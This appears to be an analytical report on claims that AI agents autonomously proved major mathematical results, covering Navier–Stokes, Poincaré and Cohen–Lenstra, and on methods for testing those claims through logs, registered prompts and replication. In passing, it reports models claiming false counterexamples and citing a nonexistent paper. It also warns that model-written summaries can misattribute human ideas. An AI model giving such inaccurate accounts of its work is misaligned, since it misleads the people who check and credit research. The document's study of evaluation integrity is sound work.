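新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) summarises the main paper's account of the division of labour. The best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed the average for fields up to size *X* to grow roughly like *X*^(1/4), which is 1,000 when *X* is a trillion. Cogentic first reduced this to a power of the logarithm of *X* and then to a fixed constant. The researchers then pushed it to aim for the exact value, and it eventually proved that the average is 2.

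One of Cogentic's main steps was to replace a relation of degree five with two of degree three. Suppose *x* is in the 5-torsion, so that 5*x* = 0, and let *y* = 2*x*. Then 2*y* = 4*x* = −*x*. The relations 2*x* = *y* and 2*y* = −*x* are together equivalent to 5*x* = 0, and mathematicians already had good geometric methods for relations of degree three that had worked for 3-torsion.

According to 新智元, Pagano saw the proof's central idea only after Cogentic had finished the proof. Pagano then generalised the idea from 5 to every odd prime and gave it back to the agents. They used it to prove the second paper's theorem about 3-torsion and to find a better bound for 7-torsion.

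Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) gives people a larger role, describing both the initial discovery and the later advances as work under Pagano's guidance. The two accounts are compatible if the early guidance meant deciding what to aim for next. Cogentic's coordinating program couldn't have supplied any mathematical direction, since its rules forbid it to guess the answer or favour an approach. The decision to go on mattered, because without it the agents might have stopped at a constant bound, but it involved far less mathematics than Alpöge's choice of a toy setting. The second paper is a true collaboration, in which a person supplied the general method and agents applied it.

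Agents also did much of the checking and some of the writing. Cogentic produced Lean proofs of the main theorems, and Aletheia 2 helped polish the papers. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the public record consisted of the two papers, totalling 261 pages, and that DeepMind had not posted the Lean code by 5 December.

### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

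An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture said that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly.

The most visible human contribution here is the theory behind the proof. The papers reach the result in two ways, one of which uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich invented to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) is delighted that this argument follows a programme Morrison helped to develop. *AI稱推翻四維龐加萊猜想 6篇待審* (范, 2026) reports that the Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu was also excited, because the argument has some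 new ideas and uses Manolescu's own research. The model's argument depended on this earlier work much as Perelman's proof of the original Poincaré conjecture depended on Hamilton's and Thurston's.

It is much less clear what people did during the run. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) notes that the papers name only OpenAI as author and that the company's repository labels them as raw research output, which suggests that the model wrote them with little or no human editing. None of these accounts says who picked the problem, what the prompt was or whether anyone redirected the model, so the 177-page main paper could have come from one long run or from weeks of exchanges with specialists.

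Lean has checked the other route, which uses equations from mathematical physics. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one exotic sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the papers establish infinitely many. Morrison, who helped invent the theory behind the lasagna argument, has started a public project to write a Lean proof of that argument too, and invites other people to work on it with their AI systems.

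### The cases side by side

The quality of the record has little to do with how famous the result is. The eigenweights paper has the fullest record, and few people outside arithmetic geometry would otherwise have heard of it. In the table, "unclear" means that published accounts do not make clear who did the job.

| Case | Chose the problem | Steered the run | Found the argument | Checked it | Wrote it up | Public record | Overall |
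|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | People | Nobody | AI | Both | People | Prompts, outputs, paper | Close to a single prompt |
| Anderson's conjecture | People | Nobody; people fetched files | AI | AI, with Lean | Unclear | The team's account | Close to a single prompt |
| Unit distance | People | Nobody, as far as is known | AI | Both | Unclear | Prompt, proof, Lean version | Close to a single prompt |
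| Jacobian | People | Unclear | Unclear | Both | Unclear | The counterexample | Cannot be classified |
| Ten proofs | Unclear | Unclear | AI, using uncredited ideas in at least one case | Both | People, at least in part | Paper, Lean proofs, reconstructed reasoning | Cannot be classified |
| Riemann | People | People, with AI leading near the end | Both | Both | Nobody yet | Lean proof, Alpöge's note | Guided |
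| Cohen–Lenstra | Unclear | People | AI for the main theorem; both for the second paper | Both | Both | Two papers | Guided |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré | Unclear | Unclear | AI | Lean; people have begun | Probably AI | Six papers, Lean proof | Cannot be classified |

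## Was the Navier–Stokes proof autonomous?

OpenAI's agents seem to have found the mathematics of the Navier–Stokes proof themselves, but the company's staff steered the search several times during the run. The proof therefore counts as autonomous if the AI only has to have found the argument, but not if people also have to stay out of the run. There is also a dispute over whether the proof drew on the ideas of Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had put drafts of closely related work into an OpenAI tool. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in enough detail for readers to examine most of the human decisions one by one.

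### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. They treat it as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*, and ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is an outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means the fluid does not compress. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense. But nobody knew whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite somewhere in finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or a singularity. The speed of a real fluid cannot become infinite, so a blowup means the equations have stopped describing the fluid.

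The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements:

- **A.** In unlimited space and with no outside force, smooth motion always stays smooth.
- **B.** The same holds in a periodic box, where fluid that leaves through one side comes back in through the opposite one.
- **C.** In unlimited space, smooth motion can break down under some smooth outside force.
- **D.** The same can happen in a periodic box.

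A and C are not exact opposites, because only C allows a force. A proof of C leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

OpenAI's agents proved C, and D follows from the same construction. For every positive viscosity, they found a smooth force that sets a fluid moving from rest and makes its speed grow without bound in finite time. The force acts only in a bounded region, and the fluid's total energy stays finite.

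Any flow satisfies the first equation for some force, because one can calculate the left-hand side and call the result *f*. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. OpenAI's proof paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, builds such a flow around a vortex in which fluid spirals inward and flows out along the axis. If *τ* is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the core shrinks like *τ*^(1/2) and its speed grows like *τ*^(−1/2−*h*), where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. If *h* is 0.005, then when the time left falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and its flow about 105 times faster. The core's energy still falls about 87-fold, because the fast region shrinks so quickly.

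On its own, this vortex would need an infinite force in the ring where it joins the calmer fluid outside. The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses in the ring. They draw energy from the surrounding flow and move momentum to where it is missing, which cancels the infinite part of the force.

### The work that came before

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing blowups with an outside force. Most people working on such problems used computer simulations and then proved that the simulation errors were harmless. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Martínez-Zoroa pioneered a method that didn't use computers in a 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised.

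Their method builds the flow in layers. Each layer is a fine ripple that the existing flow amplifies, and that ripple then helps amplify a finer one. A very low ripple can still be very steep. For example, a wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of one million has a slope of up to 1,000. Infinitely many layers within a finite time can therefore produce a singularity. Tao (2026) notes that the fine layers barely disturb the coarse ones.

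Keeping the force smooth is difficult because each layer needs its own smooth force, and infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 the pair had obtained a blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Córdoba and two co-authors (2025) did the same for the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid of uneven density. Their force was only slightly smoother than one that can be differentiated once, but the Millennium problem requires a force that can be differentiated any number of times.

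Buckmaster, who works at New York University, and Alpöge took up this programme. Buckmaster says that progress was slow for most of a year, until they obtained blowups with a smooth force for both Boussinesq and Euler on 15 August 2026. According to their paper, *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, they gave Claude ideas from their own earlier work and other people's, and tried various forms of solution with it until one led to a blowup. They correct each new layer more accurately than the last, so that the leftover forces add up to a smooth force. Alpöge and Buckmaster credit this principle to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Lean verified the proof a week after they obtained the blowups.

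They believed they had a proof for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes itself. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) judged in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that their method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

### The run and its human decisions

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. The table lists what its staff did with the model, roughly in order, and what each decision gave the agents.

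| What staff did | What the agents got from it |
|---|---|
| Heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set agents to work on all the open ones | Resources; the rumour also gave staff a reason to think the problems were within reach |
| Gave versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups of agents, and C and D to others | The problem, with no information about which version is true |
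| Added easier problems, including Euler without an outside force | Some mathematical judgement, since experts saw Euler as a step towards Navier–Stokes |
| Moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes after nearly 100 agents had solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours | Resources, which staff directed by judging what looked promising |
| Gave those agents the Euler solution | Mathematics that other agents had found and people had picked out as relevant |
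| Asked groups to explore different approaches | General advice |
| Replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer | Resources |
| Had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merge the most useful insights from each group, and used them in follow-up prompts | The agents' own mathematics, and information about which ideas to pursue |
| Had GPT-6 Astra write and check a Lean version | Nothing, since the proof was already complete |

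The agents finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first ones started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. If the Euler agents took 50 hours and started no earlier than the others, the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution for at most 38 of the 88 hours.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or some 13 million per agent. All the problems together used 300 billion, which Willison prices at $15 million using GPT-6 Astra's public rates, and Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that. The internal model's real cost may differ, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives also put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". Few mathematicians could pay for such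 a search, but the spending supplied no mathematical ideas, so it does not make the proof any less the agents' own.

Staff gave version C to some groups and the opposite task to others, so the assignments did not reveal whether the equations blow up, even though the agents given version C did not have to decide that themselves. Giving version C to every group would have been a hint.

The Euler solution is a harder case. Agents found it, but staff chose Euler as a warm-up problem and then decided that its solution would help with Navier–Stokes. Any specialist would have made the same choice, but it still required mathematical judgement that the agents did not have to exercise.

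People may have contributed most at the step where the insights were merged. OpenAI says that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results and that the successful group "was guided" in this way. Staff decided when to merge the insights, but OpenAI's account doesn't make clear whether they also chose or edited what Codex passed on.

### What Buckmaster was told

Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI twice on Sunday 6 September. He says that OpenAI had told Alpöge the proof took "very little human input", and that on the calls he saw a prompt and was told the model had been given just the problem statement. Later in the conversation, he says, he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem, starting with the unforced version. The team had first tried the model on easier problems, including Euler, and had used Codex to write even the prompt he saw.

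Two days later OpenAI published an account that agrees with most of this, so the two sides disagree less about what happened than about how to describe it. "Very little human input" may be fair if it refers to the amount of mathematics that people typed, but it poorly describes a run that a team redirected several times. Scientific American initially reported Buckmaster as alleging that OpenAI had finished the work with a single prompt, which is also wrong according to OpenAI's account.

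The priority dispute is narrow. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove the forced Euler result, and the pair do not claim to have proved Navier–Stokes before OpenAI. OpenAI says it offered them a joint announcement. Buckmaster says he received two proposals, one for the two sides to publish a day apart and the other for him to write up the Navier–Stokes result without Alpöge and credit OpenAI's model. He declined both and released the pair's results just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that the affair had prompted an open letter from 25 Fields medallists by 11 September.

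Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a force. He knew of almost nobody else taking that route, and he doubted that a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because versions C and D of the problem explicitly allow a force, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

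But assigning versions C and D was a hint if staff added them only after hearing that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using a force. Buckmaster says he was told that work began on the unforced problem, and OpenAI does not say when it first gave agents those versions.

The decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes raises a similar question, because staff may have had outside information about which Millennium problem was most promising when they moved the agents. OpenAI attributes the decision to the Euler solution, which is a good enough reason. By the timings it gives, that solution arrived on 3 September at the earliest, the same day that Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumour was probably about him and Alpöge. The email did not name the problem, but Buckmaster is known for his work on fluids. OpenAI also says that by 6 September it believed, from the rumour, that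 the pair had solved Navier–Stokes.

### How similar the proofs are

At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* adds that the Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a method similar to theirs.

The papers themselves give almost the opposite impression. OpenAI's Euler paper, *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, adds one small oscillation after another, and each amplifies the next. This resembles the layered method, except that the oscillations are already present in the starting motion and need no force. By October the paper cited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and noted the resemblance. In the Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, a single shrinking vortex produces the infinite speed, and the pulses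 keep the force smooth. The Navier–Stokes paper's review of earlier work does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, though the proof, like their work, uses a force and small oscillations that a larger flow amplifies.

Neither the resemblances nor the differences show whether OpenAI's system had seen the unpublished drafts. The resemblances could come from ideas that were already in print. The differences could arise even if the system had seen a draft, because a model could learn from it that a smooth force is achievable and then find another way to achieve it.

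### The drafts in Codex

Alpöge and Buckmaster say that throughout their collaboration they generally put all their intermediate write-ups into Codex. Someone could have looked up these write-ups and used them in prompts to OpenAI's system, or the system could have been trained on them.

OpenAI denies the first claim, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Bubeck told reporters that staff had not prompted the models with the pair's prompts or proofs.

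OpenAI has given two different answers about whether Buckmaster's use of Codex could have influenced the system through training. Buckmaster says that when he asked on the calls, he got no reply. In its announcement on 8 September, the company called it unlikely but said "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. De-identified data has names and similar details removed, but it can still contain a mathematical argument. The next evening, OpenAI told The New York Times it was "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had affected the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes that statement.

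The denial goes back two months from the statement, to early July, so it covers the breakthrough of 15 August and everything after it. It does not cover the earlier months of the collaboration, when the pair were working through the literature and improving preliminary results. If drafts from those months entered the training data, they would have contained less of the final argument, but they could still have shown the model which approach two experts thought worth pursuing.

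No public evidence shows that the drafts influenced the proof, and Buckmaster says he does not know whether they did and is not accusing anyone. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is in the company's records.

### The unforced proofs of November

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They also released one for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. Both proofs have Lean versions. The Navier–Stokes result settles the question OpenAI's proof of C left open. It also means the agents OpenAI had asked to prove version A were trying to prove something false.

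Tao (2026) explains the method behind the Navier–Stokes proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematicians used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats a pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Specialists had thought this approach might work. It is quite different from OpenAI's proof, which uses a vortex and pulses.

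Nobody presents the November proofs as autonomous. Tao describes the AI assistance as heavy in both. He calls the Euler proof human-readable, but the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work before it reads like a professional proof. OpenAI's agents had already found an unforced Euler blowup in September, so agents and a team of mathematicians using AI tools reached the same conclusion on Euler. On Navier–Stokes, the human-guided team got the stronger result, but it did so 11 weeks later and possibly with better models, so we can't tell from these two cases how much the guidance helped.

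### The verdict under each definition

OpenAI's run would clearly have broken the rules of First Proof's second batch, which let nobody interact with a system after it starts. The first batch's rules are less strict, but they forbid people to supply mathematical ideas or help isolate the core of a problem. The run probably breaks those rules too, because staff chose the Euler problem as a stepping stone and told the agents to build on its solution, which is close to telling them where the difficulty lies.

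If OpenAI's account is complete, the proof would probably get an A (essentially autonomous) on Google DeepMind's scale, because the agents generated the core mathematics. It would drop to a C (collaboration) if the follow-up prompts contained an essential idea from a staff member. Tian and Narayanan's separate scales describe the case better. People supplied the question (F-0), agents did most of the solving but researchers redirected them (between S-1 and S-2), and Lean checked the proof (A-3). The only remaining question about the proof's correctness is whether the formal statement matches the official one.

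Some of the missing evidence should be easy to produce, since OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts. Five kinds of record would settle most of what remains:

- **The dated prompts for versions C and D** would show whether OpenAI tried a force before it could have heard that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using one.
- **The follow-up prompts that Codex wrote**, with any edits by staff, would show whether people added mathematical ideas.
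- **Staff messages from 1 to 5 September** would show what OpenAI knew about the rumour when it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes.
- **The agents' browsing logs** would show which papers they read, including those by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.
- **Training-data records for the whole year of the collaboration** would show whether any of the pair's drafts reached the model.

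## How can an outsider test a claim of autonomy?

Outsiders can test a claim of autonomy well only if someone prepares for the test before the run. Ideally, a third party chooses the problems, runs the system and keeps the logs. If a company announces a result without this preparation, outsiders can study the records and repeat the run only as far as the company allows.

Claims by independent mathematicians need testing too. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians now have an incentive to overstate what AI contributed to their work, because doing so brings much more publicity.

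Each of the main methods guards against a different kind of hidden help:

| Method | What it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of problems in advance | Reporting only the successes | A list of easy problems |
| Seal the solutions | Copying an unpublished solution | A similar argument that is already public |
| Register the prompt | Rewording the question after seeing the answers | Private practice runs |
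| Have a third party run the system once | Hints during the run; picking the best of several attempts | Anything that happens on the AI company's servers |
| Block or log network access | Unnoticed lookups | What the model learned in training |
| Publish the full transcript | Hidden hints in that run | Other runs that nobody published |
| Search the reasoning for copied solutions | Copying that is visible in the text | Solutions the model absorbed in training |
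| Replay the prompt | A lucky run; help that came after the prompt | Hints in the prompt itself |
| Remove one hint at a time | Crediting the model with a person's idea | Hints that nobody recognises as hints |
| Train a model only on old texts | Having read the solution | Hints from people who know the solution |

### Before and during the run

Registering a prompt means publishing its exact text before anyone runs it. A company that wants to keep the text secret for a while can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Changing a single letter changes the code, so readers can later confirm that the company ran the prompt it registered. Registration only works if the company also reports the registered runs that failed.

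First Proof's organisers seal the solutions, run each system once and publish the logs. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* has stricter limits on network access. The agent works offline with a library of papers that stops at 2022, so it can't look up a recent solution.

A log of a system's actions is useful even if the system's reasoning is secret. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, describes two runs of the model Grok-4 on a geometry question. Grok-4's developer doesn't release even a summary of the model's reasoning, so nobody could tell how the model got its formula. But the logs show that it looked up a number sequence in the OEIS in one run and downloaded textbooks in the other.

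### Tests with a knowledge cutoff

The surest way to prevent a model from reading a solution during training is to train it only on texts older than the solution. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had proposed an ambitious version of this test. He suggested training a model only on knowledge from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

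If a model trained only on text from before 1911 produced general relativity, that would be strong evidence of originality but weaker evidence of autonomy, because whoever writes the prompt knows the answer. Even asking for a theory of gravity in which space and time are curved would give away the central idea. Later knowledge could also leak into the training data, for example through a modern preface to an old physics book. A failure would be hard to interpret, since far less text exists from before 1911 than a modern model trains on.

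Open problems, such as those in *FrontierMath Erdős*, allow an easier cutoff test, but only until somebody solves them and the solutions enter later models' training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping the conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. The 2022 limit on the stored papers is a weaker safeguard because it restricts what the agent can look up but not the model's training data.

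### Repeating the run

A reported success may have been picked out of hundreds of runs. Repeating the run shows whether this is likely. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports eight independent trials on a public model. The conjecture says that for any finite set of numbers, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs take nearly as many different values as possible. GPT-5.5 Pro disproved it for the real numbers in seven of the eight trials. In the other trial, its argument was incomplete, and the model did not present it as finished.

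Eight trials are enough to show that the success was not just luck, although the true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. They can't show whether the prompts contained a hint, because a hint would have helped in every trial. After checking its unit distance proof, OpenAI (2026) also measured how often its models solved that problem with different amounts of computing. This evidence is useful, but it comes from the company making the claim.

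Running the same prompt on a different system can help show whether the prompt contained hints. Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia's prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computing, but failed on all three eigenweights prompts. If those prompts had revealed the method, Deep Think would probably have found it too, so its failure is modest evidence that Aletheia supplied the idea.

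### Removing one hint at a time

The most direct way to measure how much a hint helped is to remove it and rerun the system. This takes many runs because results vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Puzzling-Bench* compared scores on puzzles with and without their hints, and also reran 215 puzzles that had no hints to remove. Overall accuracy on those 215 changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right.

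Comparing one run with a hint to one run without it provides very little evidence about whether the hint mattered on a single open problem. If a system solves the problem half the time with or without the hint, there is still a 25% chance that it will succeed in the run with the hint and fail in the run without it.

The value of a hint also depends on who wrote it and which model receives it. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested three kinds of hint on a group of experimental-science tasks where models must give ranges for their estimates. One produced no detectable change in the score for these ranges, and another improved it only for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models. The third, which the researchers wrote after reading the models' logs on the test tasks, improved every model's median score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, and the benefit persisted on new tasks. A person who has watched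 a system fail can apparently write a much better hint, so follow-up prompts deserve even more scrutiny than the opening one.

*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) withholds a paper's theorem from a model, gives it selected parts of the surrounding mathematics and asks it for the most natural conjecture. The model must also report whether any knowledge of the hidden theorem leaked into its answer. That report is weak evidence, since a model may be unable to identify where an idea came from.

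In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses how to measure the size of a hint. He and some colleagues informally define a proof's difficulty as the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert could try every possible series, so they adjust the measure to 2*ᵏ* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then needs. Ten bits of hints allow 1,024 possible series.

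A hint carries more information when it is surprising. "Look for a counterexample" is formally one bit, because the only alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers, who had thought a little about the unit distance problem, had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. If experts give a conjecture a 5% chance of being false, a hint that it is false carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits.

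An outsider could in principle score each human message in a transcript by how unlikely the system was to try the same thing unprompted, though nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate those probabilities. By this measure, a three-word message can matter more than a page of instructions if it suggests something the system was less likely to try on its own.

### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who did what, in order. Their card for the eigenweights paper has six entries, which alternate between a person and Aletheia:

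1. A person asks for the eigenweights of groups of type A, one of the standard families of symmetry groups.
2. Aletheia gives a fully correct solution, and the card lists the mathematical tools it used.
3. The person asks the same for type C.
4. Aletheia solves this too, by adapting the same tools.
5. The person asks for type D.
6. Aletheia adapts the tools again.

The card shows that the person only asked questions, and it links to the raw prompts and outputs so a specialist can check whether those questions contained hints. However, it omits earlier failures and the number of runs. DeepMind's team also wrote the entries itself, including the judgement that each solution was fully correct.

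### Schmitt's labelled paper

A more detailed method is to label every passage. Schmitt (2025), in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves*, marks human text with a blue bar or underlining and AI text in another colour, and links to examples of the conversations behind it. (This is the Johannes Schmitt who later worked on ProofCouncil.)

The result concerns numbers that geometers calculate for families of curves. Each number depends on a list of exponents with a fixed total, and Schmitt asked which list gives the largest number. The theorem is that the maximum always occurs when the exponents are as equal as possible. For example, in one simple family with six exponents that add up to 3, the list 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 gives 1, while 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 6. The proof shows that moving one unit at a time from a larger exponent to a smaller one never lowers the number.

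Schmitt chose the question as a toy problem for a hackathon. Claude noticed the pattern in the simplest case while setting up the software, and an automated search soon arrived at balanced lists. Schmitt then submitted the conjecture to *IMProofBench*, where several runs of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro found the same proof strategy without human intervention. The paper also reports that some models proved only the simplest case, some claimed false counterexamples, at least one cited a paper that does not exist, and the only run of GPT-5.1 failed. But it doesn't give the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

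The paper prints GPT-5's proof almost unchanged, and Schmitt points out the one formula he had to correct. The coloured labels show who wrote each passage, but not necessarily who had the idea. For one section, Claude wrote prose from a Lean file, which it had based on GPT-5's proof with occasional guidance from Schmitt. A single AI label can't convey those steps, so the methodology section and the linked conversations are more useful than the labels for testing a claim of autonomy.

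The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that labelling every paragraph takes a lot of time, and that the boundary between human and AI work is unclear when a person writes the prompt, then selects and corrects the output. Both objections are fair. Labelling was manageable for a short paper with one author but would be much harder for a long collaboration.

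### The dialog report

In November 2026, Eigner and colleagues proposed a "dialog report", which focuses on decisions instead of passages. An AI system writes it from the record of a finished collaboration, numbering the substantive messages and quoting the human ones word for word.

The report's main measure is a "correction ledger", which counts the messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. It counts the person's corrections and the AI's separately. "Try the same method on type C" would count because it changes the scope, but "use shorter sentences" would not. The report also identifies "inflection points", where the research changed direction, and describes what the person and the AI each contributed there.

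Eigner and colleagues leave out an overall AI share because nobody can add a conceptual correction to thousands of lines of generated code. They admit that the counts depend on the classification rule, so the report states the rule and gives both counts for borderline cases. The researcher then confirms how the report classifies those cases.

Dialog reports have two weaknesses as evidence. The researcher chooses the report's privacy level and may leave out ideas from a brainstorming session, even though those ideas could be the most important human contribution. Eigner and colleagues also did not test the method in their paper, as they did not produce a dialog report for their worked example.

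A frank paragraph about what the human did can sometimes be enough to judge a claim of autonomy. *The tautological ring of M₂₅ is not Gorenstein* (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra with the main idea, which came after the author had spent several days suggesting various perspectives. The approach doesn't seem to work in genus 24, and the author thinks the most important suggestion was to search for counterexamples in two other cases as well. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) credits Claude with the ideas, proofs and code. Its author chose the problems, decided when to abandon them, ran the computations and found many errors, some of which the paper describes. Readers have to trust such accounts, but they learn which human decisions mattered.

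### Why the original log is better evidence

All these records are summaries, and a summary can be no more reliable than the log behind it. The risk of error is greater when a model writes the summary after the run, as OpenAI's did for its ten proofs. For example, a system might fail with 40 approaches, then find a proof after an employee types "try number fields". A model explaining the proof later might write that number fields were the natural next step. That summary could be mathematically correct and still lead readers to credit the model with the employee's idea. The log would contain the employee's message, the time it arrived and what the system had been trying before.

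Partial logs also limit what outsiders can check. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so readers can't see what it cut. The published proof was also edited. Alon and colleagues explain that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then used Codex to improve the exposition. The editing was probably harmless, but readers would need the original output to confirm that.

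Even a complete log of a model's reasoning may leave some of that reasoning out. Gowers suggests that a lot of additional thought could lie behind each step the model writes down. The log is still the best evidence of human help, because it is easier to record what people typed than how a model thinks.

### Four objections

**Companies can publish logs selectively.** A company could release the one run that had no human help and leave out 20 that did. Registering runs in advance makes this harder, and having a third party run the system mostly solves the problem. Asking for transcripts afterwards helps much less. In the informal community round that followed First Proof's second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for complete transcripts and a record of the resources they used, but did not formally verify autonomy.

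The best models are private, but a company can let outsiders test one without releasing it to the public. Adamczewski and Bloom tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and could report both its failures and its successes. First Proof excludes private models because it wants to tell the public about systems they can use.

Feng and colleagues call research problems "single use" because once a solution is published, a model with internet access can find it. Outsiders can still test a claim of autonomy by rerunning the prompt on the original version of the model with internet access blocked, since that model can't have learned from a solution that didn't exist when it was trained. A company could also let outsiders repeat the run before it publishes the proof.

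**Some interactions are too tangled to record on a card.** Feng and colleagues' card for a generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 has only five entries, but when they tried to repeat the work on Deep Think, they found the interaction "too messy to replicate exactly". This is a good reason not to rely on cards, but software can still log a messy conversation in full. If the full log is too long to be useful, Feng and colleagues suggest releasing at least the main prompts and outputs that contain the essential new ideas from the AI. The authors would then decide which ideas were essential, so outsiders should be able to see the rest on request.

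### A checklist for two claims

Two of OpenAI's announcements from 2026 show how much difference a published prompt makes. One is a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, and the other is the ten proofs from August. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a triangular pyramid, for example, the outlines of the four faces do this.

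OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* begins with definitions and the statement of the conjecture. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt includes instructions to use up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the run took just under an hour, so a prompt is not a reliable record of the run that follows.

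| Question | Cycle double cover | Ten proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders know how many problems and runs it took? | Unclear | No |
| Can they read the prompt? | Yes | No |
| Does the prompt contain a mathematical idea? | Probably not; most of it is about effort | Unknown |
| Does a log show whether anyone stepped in? | Unclear | No, there is only a model's reconstruction |
| Can outsiders repeat the run? | Yes, the model is public | Not without the prompts |
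| Does the write-up credit its sources? | Bloom criticised the lack of citations | Not in at least one case |

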